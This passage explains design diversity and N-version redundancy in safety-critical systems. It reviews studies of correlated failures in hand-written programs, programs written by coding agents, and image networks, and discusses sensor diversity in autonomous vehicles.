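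Faults in different programs are sometimes negatively correlated. Bishop describes a follow-up to the English, Norwegian and Finnish project in which researchers switched individual faults on and off and measured how often each pair caused failures on the same input. Some pairs were strongly negatively correlated because one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so they could never cause failures on the same input. Littlewood and colleagues nevertheless see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real project. When Littlewood and Miller applied their model to the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment, the correlation was positive.

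Forcing diversity can also make a system less safe. If B suits the task much less well than A, two A versions may be safer than one of each, even though A and B have different weaknesses. When the two methods are equally good and the system needs only one correct version, forced diversity always helps on average. Littlewood and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed for two-out-of-three voting.

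Experiments with a few dozen programs cannot show how much a single choice, such as the language, contributes. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, used far more programs, taken from Online Judge, a website that automatically judges solutions to programming problems submitted by people all over the world. Van der Meulen's doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), puts the whole collection at more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 problems.

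Van der Meulen and Revilla examined 36,123 programs written to one specification and found that pairing programs in different languages made diversity more effective. They later analysed 89,402 programs written to 60 specifications. Most of the earlier observations held up, but the benefit of using different languages, though visible, appeared small. Using a different language does little to prevent faults that arise because a programmer has misunderstood the problem. The programs were short competition entries and were not written by safety engineers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to industry.

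Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, extend the model to versions that receive different inputs and expect positive correlation there too. They also consider whether the money for a second version would be better spent improving the first. The answer depends on the circumstances, and the data offer little guidance. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the more reliable versions seemed to gain more from being combined, while in the NASA study the gains were smaller under the conditions in which single versions were more reliable.

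### Versions written by AI models

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, have made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used them to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification, the 200-case entry test and a million new random inputs. They tried 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, 48 of which produced a program that passed the entry test.

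More than half of the 48 programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Changing the language or the agent did not reliably make programs fail on different inputs. Ron and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, where both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

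Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and let each group vote. Mean failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for triples, and 11,844 of the triples never failed. Much of the drop is due to one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all single-program failures. The other 47 averaged about 173. Voting is good at suppressing an outlier like this, and no triple failed more than 419 times. But 419 was also the 95th and 99th percentile of the triples' failure counts, which suggests that many programs failed on the same block of inputs and that voting could not correct those failures.

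The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification required. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. These programs therefore reported that some points did not fit when they did.

Another group of failures came from a passage in the specification that leaves unclear which of two angles a program should compare with a threshold. Both angles give the same result in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make the results differ. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the angle failures better than the circle failures, where the specification seems clear and the geometry is easy to get wrong. The passage about angles was ambiguous even though Knight and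 Leveson had revised the specification after an earlier experiment. They believed that none of the common faults in their experiment came from its wording.

A single task cannot show whether such results are typical. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered 224 programming problems with twelve language models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. For each group of programs they calculated

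effectiveness = actual gain from voting / gain expected if failures were independent

The result was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. It fell below 0.3 when one model wrote all the programs in a group. Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved without any error from 0.88 to 0.91.

The choice of model mattered much more than the language or the prompt, which agrees with van der Meulen and Revilla's finding about languages. Part of the shortfall may arise because the independent baseline treats all tests of a problem as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that hard tests alone would make failures coincide, even without similarities between the models. Nogueira and colleagues partly allowed for this by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately when they measured shared failures. They also inspected faulty programs by hand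 and found that programs that failed on different tests often contained the same underlying mistake.

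## N-version design applied to models, training data and teams

Unlike a conventional program, a learned component gets most of its behaviour from data. Developers who want diverse versions can therefore vary the training data as well as the model and the team, and Morikawa and Matsubara ask for all three. Each kind of variation removes some shared faults but not others.

A hypothetical labelling error helps to tell them apart. Suppose a company tells its labellers to draw a box around every pedestrian in its training images but defines a pedestrian as someone on foot, so they leave out everyone in a wheelchair. This is worse than having no wheelchair users in the images, because training normally treats everything outside the boxes as background. If the network detects a wheelchair user during training, the algorithm counts the detection as a false alarm and adjusts the weights to make such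 detections less likely.

| Lever | What developers vary | Shared faults it can remove | Shared faults it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Architecture, loss function, starting weights | Weaknesses of one network design | Anything wrong or missing in the data |
| Training data | The images, the labels or both | Gaps in one collection, slips by one group of labellers | Errors in common labelling rules |
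| Team | People, tools, labelling rules | Bugs in one team's tools, one team's reading of the requirement | Errors in the requirement itself |

### Different models

Developers can vary a network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), its loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) or its initialisation (the starting weights). A different architecture can avoid a weakness specific to one design. For example, a network that shrinks the image early may miss a distant child who covers only a few pixels, while one that keeps the full resolution for longer may still detect the child.

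None of this helps detect the wheelchair user the labellers left out, because all the versions train on the same bounding boxes. A more capable architecture may only reproduce that omission more closely.

In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025), Wen, Mendonça and colleagues measured how often networks with different architectures misclassify the same images. They trained three image networks, AlexNet, LeNet and ResNet50, on the same photographs of German traffic signs. On 12,630 test images, the networks each got between 4% and 8% wrong. For each pair, Wen and colleagues divided the number of images both networks got wrong by the number the worse network got wrong. This overlap averaged 0.44.

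If the networks had failed independently at those error rates, the overlap would have averaged about 0.05. Two identical copies would have had an overlap of 1. Changing the architecture therefore removed more than half of the overlap, but the remainder was still about nine times what would be expected if the networks failed independently.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, ran an older experiment that separates the effects of training data, architecture and initialisation method more cleanly. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise either handwritten letters or small photographs of animals and machines. Each of the three factors was either the same or different for the two networks in a pair, which gave eight combinations, and they ran each one ten times.

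The correlation between the two networks' failures is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if both networks fail on exactly the same images. When the networks shared their training data, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 or 0.74 for photographs, whether or not the architecture and initialisation method differed, so training two designs gave no more diversity than training the same design twice.

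Those designs differed only slightly, however. One architecture had an extra layer, and the two initialisation methods were variants of the same scheme. The result does not rule out a larger benefit from very different architectures.

Changing the loss function targets shared failures more directly. Gottschalk and colleagues added a term that penalises one network for giving a high probability to the other's wrong answer. If the first network reads a Q as an O, the term penalises the second for giving O a high probability too. Loss functions of this kind could reduce the average correlation to zero, but they made the individual networks worse. Groups of up to five networks still performed far worse than would be expected if their failures were independent.

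A term like this cannot help detect the wheelchair user either, because it takes effect only when a network's output differs from the label. The label omits the wheelchair user, so the output of a network that misses them matches it.

### Different training data

The easiest way to vary the data is to split one dataset in two and train each version on its own part. This keeps some sampling accidents from affecting both versions, such as a single odd image that distorts what a network learns about cyclists. But both parts come from the same cities, cameras and labellers, and the wheelchair users have no bounding boxes in either part.

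A second option is to have another group label the same images. This can remove careless slips, because two groups seldom overlook the same person by chance, but it doesn't remove the wheelchair error if both groups follow the same instructions. A third option is to collect new images on other roads and in other seasons. If the instructions stay the same, developers may photograph many more wheelchair users and still leave all of them without a box. Only new labelling rules would correct the error, and new images help most when combined with them.

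Gottschalk and colleagues tested only the first option, splitting each dataset into two halves. Of the three things they varied, this had the largest effect on the correlation. The table shows pairs with different architectures and initialisation methods. The last two rows are calculated from their averages, on the assumption that both networks in a pair have the same error rate p. With correlation ρ,

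P(both wrong) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

| | Letters, same data | Letters, separate halves | Photographs, same data | Photographs, separate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 91.1% | 89.6% | 72.1% | 66.3% |
| Correlation of failures | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Both wrong | 6.5% | 6.5% | 22.6% | 25.9% |
| Both wrong if independent | 0.8% | 1.1% | 7.8% | 11.4% |

The lower correlation did not make the pairs safer. For letters, both networks were wrong together as often with separate data as with shared data. For photographs, they were wrong together more often with separate data, because each network had become less accurate.

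The reason accuracy fell is unclear, since Gottschalk and colleagues say that every network trained on half the data. A developer who could afford a second full-sized dataset might avoid the loss. If the letter networks had kept their 91.1% accuracy and had a correlation of 0.58, both would have been wrong on about 5.5% of images instead of 6.5%, a modest gain for the price of a second dataset.

Some shared failures occur because certain images are hard for any network, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. To allow for this, Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most uncertain group, networks that differed in all three respects still had correlations of 0.27 for letters and 0.23 for photographs. Uncertainty is only a rough measure of difficulty, so differences in difficulty within the group may still explain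 some of the correlation.

The correlation was close to 1 in the group where the networks were most confident. When one of them was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too. Mislabelled test images could produce this pattern, because two good networks would both give the true answer and be counted as wrong. Whatever the cause, a car could not detect such failures by checking for disagreement or low confidence.

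### Different teams

Separate teams can have their own engineers, software tools and labelling rules. This protects against, for example, a bug in one team's image-preparation code or one team's habit of discarding blurred photographs. Guidance from the golf cart project, hosted by the University of York, also suggests using diverse tool chains to avoid having to show that a complex tool is reliable.

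Of the three approaches, using separate teams has the best chance of correcting the wheelchair error. A second team that writes its own labelling rules may well include people in wheelchairs. But if the car maker's requirement says that the system must detect "persons on foot", both teams can follow it carefully and still leave out wheelchair users. And if only one of three teams includes them, a majority vote will discard that team's correct detections.

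Experience in aviation suggests that it is hard to keep development teams independent. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) report in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* that Boeing used several teams for the 7J7, an aircraft project that led to the flight controls of the 777. The teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. On the 777, different teams wrote the software in the same language, and most of the diversity came from the processors and compilers.

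Labelling raises the same kind of questions, such as whether "pedestrian" includes someone pushing a bicycle, a child on a scooter, or a person sitting in a car with the door open. If one office answers them for every team, its answers end up in every dataset.

Airbus used four different programs in the A320's flight control computers but treated the differences as an extra precaution and did not relax the quality requirements for any program. Ashmore and colleagues conclude from the two aircraft that developers cannot rely on design diversity to protect against shared software failures.

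Separate development teams produce several versions, which can all run in the car. A test team that is independent of the developers instead looks for faults in a version before its release, and it provides no second output on the road. It could catch the wheelchair error if it included wheelchair users in its test images and labelled the images itself, but not if it followed the developers' labelling rules.

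No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of having separate teams develop learned components. In the studies by Gottschalk and by Wen, each study's researchers trained all of its networks. The closest evidence comes from conventional software, where programs by students at two universities still failed on the same inputs. A proper test would give several teams the same requirement and budget, and let each write its own labelling rules. Researchers could then compare how often networks from different teams fail on the same inputs with how often two networks from one team do.

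### What the versions still share

Even developers who vary the models, the training data and the teams usually keep some things in common. The versions normally serve the same requirement and often process the same camera image. Teams that collect their own data may add the same public dataset to it. They may also start from the same network, pretrained by someone else on a large general collection of images, and carry its weaknesses into their own versions. Even teams that have never met can omit the same things from their labels because they follow the same industry conventions.

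Engineers can count only the failures that the test set's labels expose, so missing labels can make two versions look more independent than they are. Suppose two detectors each miss 100 labelled pedestrians, 10 of them in common. The measured overlap is 10/100, or 0.10. If both also miss the same 20 wheelchair users, whom nobody labelled, each has really missed 120 people, 30 of them in common. The true overlap is 30/120, or 0.25. Any measured overlap has this weakness, including Wen and Gottschalk's figures.

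### Cheap versions and expensive data

The cost of writing several programs has long discouraged developers from using diverse software. In *Rethinking Diversity in the Context of Autonomous Systems*, Madahar and Ashmore (2019) argue that this could change, because machine learning can make diverse versions cheaper to produce and autonomous driving can make them more useful.

Once a company has a dataset and training software, an engineer can easily produce a second detector by training a different architecture, without writing the detector by hand. In a talk on high-availability machine learning systems, Machida (2025) likewise rates the cost of N-version machine learning as low and that of N-version programming as high.

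Machida lists development teams, languages and tools among the sources of diversity for conventional programs. The list for machine learning consists of algorithms, training settings and input data and does not mention teams, which helps to explain the difference. The low cost therefore seems to apply mainly to varying the model, which cannot correct a labelling error.

Independent data costs much more. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that labelling one image takes between 5 minutes for boxes and 90 minutes for outlining everything in the scene. They calculated that this would cost between €0.78 and €22.50 per image at German wages in 2019. Labelling a second dataset of 100,000 images would therefore cost between about €78,000 and €2.25 million, excluding the cost of driving a car to collect the images and of checking the labels. Automatic labelling could reduce the cost, but if both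 teams used the same labelling model, both datasets would contain its mistakes.

Nor does a low price make versions fail differently, as Ron and colleagues found with programs written by coding agents.

Madahar and Ashmore also argue that diverse implementations can improve performance because it is difficult to specify exactly how an autonomous system should behave. If a specification defines the correct output for every case, all correct programs give the same answer, and a second program is useful only when the first has a fault. Nobody can write such a specification for recognising a pedestrian, so two reasonable detectors can each find people the other misses.

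This seems right, but vague requirements also give separate teams more chances to make the same wrong assumption. The wheelchair error began with a definition that looked sensible. In the reactor projects Bishop reviewed, the requirements were also a major source of the faults that remained after testing.

Madahar and Ashmore consider diversity across a fleet as well as within one vehicle. If different cars ran different detectors, a faulty detector would affect only some of them. That could limit the total harm, but it would not protect a person in front of an affected car.

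Ashmore and colleagues mention an even easier way to get diversity, which is to run an older release of the software beside the newest one. They advise against this if the new release fixed a safety problem. For a detector, that would rule out keeping the old version after developers had corrected the wheelchair labels.

### The case for diverse networks in safety-critical systems

Brando and colleagues describe a conflict between deep learning and functional safety standards. A network's behaviour depends on chance during training and on the particular data it has received, which does not fit the way those standards expect developers to justify a system. They propose redundancy and diversity as part of the solution. Developers who cannot show that a single network is always right can still design the system so that one network's mistake does not necessarily cause a failure.

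Gottschalk's pairs with the same design and data did not fail on exactly the same images, so chance differences between training runs can add a little diversity with almost no extra effort. However, dependence on data still affects every network that uses the same dataset.

A 2024 follow-up from the same group, *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Aldomà, Brando and colleagues), varies the training data across three networks used in sequence. A separate network, called a meta-classifier, estimates how likely the first network is to be right about an image. If the estimate is above 0.9, the system uses the first network's answer. Otherwise, the image goes to a second network, trained only on images the first stage rejected, and then, if necessary, to a third. If all three stages reject the image, the system gives no answer and the car can take a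 precaution such as slowing down.

Aldomà and colleagues tested this on German traffic signs. The first network alone classified 62.5% of the images correctly and 37.5% wrongly. The full sequence classified 64.1% correctly and 7.9% wrongly, and rejected the other 28.0%.

Most of the improvement came from letting the system reject images. The first stage misclassified 700 of 12,630 images, or under 6%, and passed 5,272 on to the later stages. The second and third networks then classified 1,739 of these, 1,436 correctly and 303 wrongly. This made the system more useful by reducing rejections, but it also added errors. When Aldomà and colleagues forced the system to classify every image, accuracy rose only to 67.3%.

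The networks were also weak. AlexNet reached 96% on the same benchmark in Wen's experiment, so a developer would gain far more by choosing a better network than by adding two poor ones. The method works with any model, but stronger networks might gain more or less from specialisation.

Only one of the three networks supplies the answer for each image. The networks do not check one another, unlike the redundant components that Morikawa and Matsubara propose, and nothing corrects a wrong answer once a meta-classifier has accepted it. A labelling error can pass through the whole sequence because the meta-classifiers learn from the same labels as the networks.

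### Driving tests with corrupted networks

Tests on still images cannot show whether diverse versions prevent crashes. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues tested up to three versions in the CARLA driving simulator in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (2024). The versions were the small, medium and large models of the YOLOv5 object detector, and all received the same input. The car followed a short single-lane route with another vehicle close in front.

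Wen and colleagues made corrupted copies of the detectors by randomly changing some of their weights, to imitate memory errors and attacks. With two or three versions running, the system accepted a detection if two versions gave the same label and their boxes overlapped closely. If no two versions agreed, it produced no output, and the car kept the same speed and steering. The researchers ran each configuration ten times.

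| Versions running | Collisions in ten runs |
|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 for each of the three models |
| One corrupted | 9 for each of the three models |
| Two healthy | 0 |
| One healthy, one corrupted | 6 or 7, depending on the models |
| Two corrupted | 9 |
| Three healthy | 0 |
| Two healthy, one corrupted | 0 for both combinations tested |
| One healthy, two corrupted | 5 or 7, depending on the models |
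| Three corrupted | 8 |

Three versions tolerated one corrupted network, as a majority vote should. With two corrupted networks, the car still crashed in at least half of the runs, but the first collision came later on average, around frame 272 or 335 depending on the combination, compared with frames 89 to 119 for a corrupted network running alone.

The two-version system performed badly when one version was corrupted. The healthy detector never caused a collision when it ran alone, but when it was paired with a corrupted one, the system did not accept its detections and the car kept driving towards the vehicle in front.

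These results provide little evidence about the effect of diversity. A single healthy network had no collisions on this route, so diverse networks had no learned mistakes to correct. Wen and colleagues also did not test three identical copies, which might have done just as well. If random corruption affects one copy, the other two still give the same answer and outvote it. Wen and colleagues tested only one short route on one map and did not measure the extra computation required.

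The 2025 study added rejuvenation, periodically reloading a detector from a safe place in memory. Wen and colleagues used the same three YOLOv5 models on eight CARLA routes in four simulated towns, with five runs per route. Each run lasted about 30 seconds. A healthy detector became corrupted after an average of 8 seconds and stopped working after another 16. In one set of runs, the system restarted only detectors that had stopped, while in the other it also reloaded one detector every 3 seconds.

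The car had no collisions in 40 runs with periodic reloading and collided in 33 of 40 runs without it. On one route, collisions increased with the reloading interval. Wen and colleagues counted none in five runs with reloading every 3 seconds, one at 5 seconds, two at 7 and three at 9.

The difference is large, but the faults arrived at an extreme rate. Wen and colleagues started from a published estimate of one failure every 24 minutes and shortened the interval to 8 seconds for the simulated runs. They also gave corrupted detectors a two-thirds chance of being the next to reload. A real car would need a way to identify corrupted detectors before it could favour them for reloading.

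Both sets of driving runs used three versions, so the comparison measures the benefit of reloading, not diversity. Wen and colleagues compared reloading and diversity in a mathematical model of a traffic-sign system, using the error overlap of 0.44 from their three networks. In this model, detectors became corrupted after an average of 1,523 seconds, and the system reloaded one every 300 seconds. Reliability is the probability that the system does not give a wrong output.

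| | Without periodic reloading | With periodic reloading |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two versions | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three versions | 0.903 | 0.953 |

One version with periodic reloading did better than three versions without it. Two versions did better than three because the system could withhold its output when they disagreed, and the model does not count withheld output as an error. The 2024 driving test is a reason to be careful with that measure, since withholding output let the car run into the vehicle ahead.

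Periodic reloading works against damage that occurs after the software starts, such as a flipped bit or an attack that alters the weights in memory. It restores the trained weights, along with any errors learned in training. A detector that has learned to ignore wheelchair users will still ignore them after a reload, and the developers would have to correct the labels and retrain it.

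## Functional-level diversity through different inputs and functions

Two networks that receive the same camera image are both affected by any flaw in it. If a pedestrian in a black coat crosses an unlit road, the coat's pixels may be as dark as those around them, and neither a different architecture nor different training data can recover what the camera did not record. With functional-level diversity, the redundant components do not all depend on that image.

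The benefit of functional-level diversity depends on how different the components are. Adding another sensor of the same type in a different place gives the least diversity. A car maker can get more by adding another type of sensor, or a component whose function limits the errors that the original component can make unnoticed.

### Another position

The driverless taxi company Waymo gets diverse inputs partly by placing sensors in different positions. Waymo (2024) describes a system with 13 cameras, four LIDARs and six radars, whose fields of view overlap all around the car. Where two cameras cover the same stretch of road, mud on one lens does not block the other's view. A van that hides a child from one camera may not hide the child from another a metre away, and low sun may dazzle only the camera that faces it.

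A second camera position does not help detect a pedestrian in a black coat, because the road is equally dark for every camera on the car. Cameras behind one windscreen also mist over together, and a production defect can affect every sensor from one supplier. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend sensors from different manufacturers on independent channels. If the same network processes all the images, gaps in its training affect all of them.

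A system with two cameras can be more fragile than one with a single camera. A stereo camera works out distance from the shift in an object's position between its two images, so mud on either lens stops the measurement.

### Another type of sensor

Lambert (2026) points out in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* that a camera needs light and contrast. A LIDAR sends out its own laser pulses and times their return, so it works as well at night as during the day. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog, rain and snow better than light does, and it measures an object's speed directly from the change in their frequency.

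The pedestrian in the black coat will therefore usually show up in the LIDAR data even when the camera image is useless. But black fabric can also absorb much of a LIDAR's infrared light, which shortens its detection range. The cases that are hard for a camera differ from those that are hard for a LIDAR, but the two sets overlap.

Weather is the most obvious condition that different sensors still share. Dense fog and falling snow hide objects from cameras and scatter laser pulses, and slush from a lorry can cover every sensor on the front of a car at once. Waymo (2025) reports driving tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions so its system could learn from them, which suggests that three types of sensor did not solve the problem by themselves. Waymo (2026) describes its newest system as suitable for extreme winter weather.

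Mounting and calibration can also create dependencies between the sensors. To tell that a shape in the image and a cluster of LIDAR points are the same person, the software needs the exact position and direction of both sensors. If a knock turns one of them by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres to the side, which may be enough to make a pedestrian on the road appear to be on the pavement. Comparing the sensors' outputs might reveal that error. But if a garage aligned both sensors to the same misplaced target, they would agree on the wrong position and the comparison would not reveal the mistake.

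Shared training labels are a less obvious reason that camera and LIDAR networks can fail together. Suppose labellers mark pedestrians in camera images, and software copies the boxes to the LIDAR data recorded at the same moment. A pedestrian in a black coat who is invisible in the image will then be unlabelled in both datasets. The LIDAR network learns to treat such a person as background, even though the laser points are in its data. Labelling the LIDAR data separately would avoid this, at extra cost.

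A map stored in the car is another kind of input, and weather cannot affect it. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai writes that the company treats detailed maps much like a sensor and finds them especially helpful in poor visibility. A map can show where the lane bends in fog, but it cannot show whether someone is standing in the lane.

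### Another function

A recognition network assigns an object to a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". Measuring distance needs no classes, and a LIDAR can do it without training labels. An omission that affects every recognition network, such as the missing boxes around wheelchair users, therefore does not affect the distance measurement. When the golf cart's network mistook a picture of a car for a bed, the mistake did not change the measured distance to the panel.

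The two functions cannot fully replace each other. A distance reading alone does not show whether the object ahead is a child who may start running or a plastic bag the car could drive over. If a car brakes for every unexplained reading, it will brake for many harmless objects. The functions can also fail together if they depend on one sensor. For example, a stereo camera that supplies both images and distances loses both in the dark.

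Waymo applies a different function at a later stage. Thirumalai describes a separate onboard system that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject a path that risks a collision. Such a check can catch bad planning, but if it uses the same list of detected objects as the planner, it can't account for a pedestrian missing from that list.

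Components with different functions do not always provide redundancy. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a radio-controlled model car in which one network classified the car's location as a straight or a corner and passed control to a network trained for that case. This worked significantly better than a single network in offline tests. However, the first network sometimes selected the wrong specialized network, and neither specialized network could correct that error.

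### The golf cart and its two kinds of disagreement

Bloomfield and colleagues studied a golf cart from TIGARS, a project that looked for gaps in the assurance of autonomous vehicles. The team modified the Yamaha cart to serve as a taxi on private property, with obstacle detection and adaptive cruise control.

The team analysed an architecture that uses two image networks for recognition, with a stereo camera and a LIDAR for distance, but the laboratory tests used only one network, a version of the YOLO detector.

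Because recognition and distance measurement are related, each can check the other. If the networks detect an object, the distance measurement should return a plausible value, and if they detect nothing, it should return no value.

| Recognition | Distance | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Plausible value | A real object, or two false readings that happen to match |
| Object | No value | A false detection, or a real object that the distance sensors missed |
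| No object | A value | A real object that the networks missed, or a false distance reading |
| No object | No value | A clear road, or a real object that both functions missed |

The second and third rows show a conflict, so the cart can at least slow down. The last row shows no conflict, so the usefulness of the check depends on how likely the two functions are to miss different objects.

Two channels that perform the same function can also disagree. If the stereo camera gives a distance of four metres and the LIDAR gives nine, the cart cannot settle the difference by majority vote. Bloomfield and colleagues say designers can either add a third channel or trust one of the two and use the other as a checker, though the second option gives up some of the benefit of diversity.

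The cart gave more weight to the LIDAR distance as long as the recognition channels had detected a vehicle, and used the stereo camera as a check. Preferring the LIDAR does harm when it is wrong and the stereo camera is right, so Bloomfield and colleagues say that anyone assessing the arrangement would need to analyse how the two channels' failures are correlated.

If the cart gives the LIDAR's distance priority only after recognition has detected a vehicle, the distance function partly depends on the function it is supposed to check. The LIDAR-based monitor for the camera's blind spot partly compensated for this because it could override the other controls. But even after the testers moved the obstacle that had caused it problems, the cart stopped much later than it should have, according to the data log.

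The tests also produced false alarms. The distances from the stereo camera did not always match the detections from YOLO, especially at close range, and the cart sometimes misclassified a stationary object at a safe distance as too close. A single brake command then made the cart stop completely before it could accelerate again. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed braking only after several brake commands in a row. That would filter out isolated errors but delay real braking. At ten frames a second, waiting for a third command takes 0.2 seconds, in which a cart moving at 20 km/h travels about a metre.

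These results come from a cramped room where the team had to scale down all the distances, and the sensors had been fairly accurate at the distances they were meant for. The simulator, by contrast, showed neither the blind-spot problem nor the low detection rate, so an engineer who used only the simulator might have concluded that the sensors covered each other well.

### Why different inputs do not guarantee independent failures

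Engineers have sometimes argued that functional diversity justifies multiplying the versions' failure probabilities. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999), in *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, examine this argument using a simple protection system, such as one that shuts down an industrial plant. One version uses pressure to decide whether to act, and the other uses temperature. The system works if at least one of them acts when it should.

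A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, and here it consists of a pressure p and a temperature t. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the difficulty θ_P(p) is the probability that a randomly drawn pressure program fails on p, and θ_T(t) is the probability that a randomly drawn temperature program fails on t.

Littlewood and colleagues begin by granting the engineers' claim in its most natural form. On each particular demand, the two versions do such different things that the failure of one reveals nothing about the other:

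P(both fail on (p, t)) = θ_P(p) × θ_T(t)

The plant does not face one particular demand, however. It faces a mixture, in which the combination (p, t) occurs with probability f(p, t). The chance that both versions fail on the next demand is therefore an average over the mixture:

P(both fail) = Σ θ_P(p) × θ_T(t) × f(p, t) = E[θ_P] × E[θ_T] + Cov(θ_P, θ_T)

This has the same form as the formula for teams that a manager forces to work differently, and Littlewood and colleagues suggest treating functional diversity as a kind of forced diversity. Here the covariance is positive if demands with a difficult pressure also tend to have a difficult temperature.

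The covariance would be zero if pressure and temperature varied independently, so that f(p, t) was the product of the probabilities of p and t. They rarely do, because heating a closed vessel raises the pressure in it, and an accident that produces an extreme value of one will often produce an extreme value of the other. In a car, the camera image and the LIDAR scan are also unlikely to vary independently, because they show the same road in the same weather at the same moment.

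The covariance could still be zero by chance, or negative, but Littlewood and colleagues are as wary of assuming this for functional diversity as they are for forced diversity. They regard functional diversity as good practice and a likely way to achieve high reliability, but they object to claiming independence without measuring it.

Even the assumption about single demands can fail. It is plausible for a pressure program and a temperature program from separate teams, but less so for a camera network and a LIDAR network whose developers used the same labelling rules. If the LIDAR network misses a wheelchair user, that is evidence that the rules left out wheelchair users, so the camera network is more likely to miss the same person.

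### Same sensors, different weather

A made-up example shows how the joint failure rate depends on the covariance. A camera and a LIDAR each fail on 0.59% of demands, where a demand is an object the car must detect. On any single demand, the sensors fail independently. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.0000348, or about one object in 29,000, which is correct only if the covariance is zero.

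In the first case, bad weather makes detection hard for both.

| Conditions | Share of demands | Camera fails | LIDAR fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Bad weather | 10% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| All demands | 100% | 0.0059 | 0.0059 | 0.000251 |

The sensors fail together on one object in 4,000, about seven times as often as the product rule predicts. Nearly all of these failures occur in bad weather.

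In the second case, night is hard only for the camera and fog is hard only for the LIDAR.

| Conditions | Share of demands | Camera fails | LIDAR fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Night | 10% | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| Fog | 10% | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| All demands | 100% | 0.0059 | 0.0059 | 0.0000108 |

Now they fail together only about a third as often as the product rule predicts, because the covariance is negative. Joint failures are 23 times as common in the first case, but an engineer who knew only the two individual failure rates could not tell the cases apart.

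The second case underestimates the camera's failure rate in fog, which obscures cameras as well. If the camera also fails on 5% of demands in fog, the joint failure rate rises to 0.000256, four times what the product rule gives for the new rates. The advantage at night remains, but joint failures in fog cancel it out.

Radar is appealing partly because a sensor that fails at different times can be worth more than one that fails less often. A hypothetical radar that missed 2% of objects whatever the weather would have constant difficulty, so it would have no covariance with any other sensor, and the product rule would hold exactly. Paired with the camera that struggles in fog, it would give a joint failure rate of 0.000216. This is slightly lower than the rate for the camera and LIDAR together, even though the radar would miss more than three times as many objects overall as the LIDAR. A real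 radar would be less consistent, because people reflect radio waves more weakly than cars do.

The example also shows why Littlewood and colleagues consider dependence hard to measure. In the second case, 10,000 recorded demands would include about 59 failures of each sensor, enough to estimate the individual rates reasonably well. But the two sensors would fail together only once in about 93,000 demands, so observing a hundred joint failures would require more than nine million demands. That is no easier than black-box testing of the complete system.

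### Several sensor types or cameras alone

Waymo and Tesla disagree about whether a driverless car needs more than one type of sensor. In a talk quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepted that people drive using only their eyes. He called cameras a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product, or for a car meant only to match human drivers. But he argued that for a car meant to be much safer than a human driver, weak sensing produces a safety curve that "flattens out way too early". Thirumalai calls multiple sensor types "indispensable".

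Waymo's sensors feed a shared network rather than separate channels. Dolgov told the podcast Cheeky Pint that encoders, which turn sensor data into a form the rest of the network can use, feed a decoder that works out how to drive. Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* quotes Dolgov as saying that the sensor types are "not backups to each other", although they also protect against physical problems such as a leaf on a camera. The car may therefore still detect its surroundings when a lens is blocked, but an error in the shared part of the network can affect how it interprets all three inputs. The driving-technology company Mobileye instead keeps cameras in a separate channel from radar and LIDAR, and bases an argument about testing on that separation.

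Tesla removed radar from its cars and now relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention", because it is unclear which sensor should prevail when they disagree with the cameras (Electrek, 2025).

The golf cart's designers faced the same question, which has no easy answer with two sensors, but removing one does not resolve the uncertainty. If a camera misses the pedestrian in the black coat and the car has no LIDAR, nothing contradicts the camera, and the car drives on. Musk's argument would be stronger if contradictions mostly came from false LIDAR or radar readings that made cars brake dangerously. That is possible, and depends on how often each kind of error occurs.

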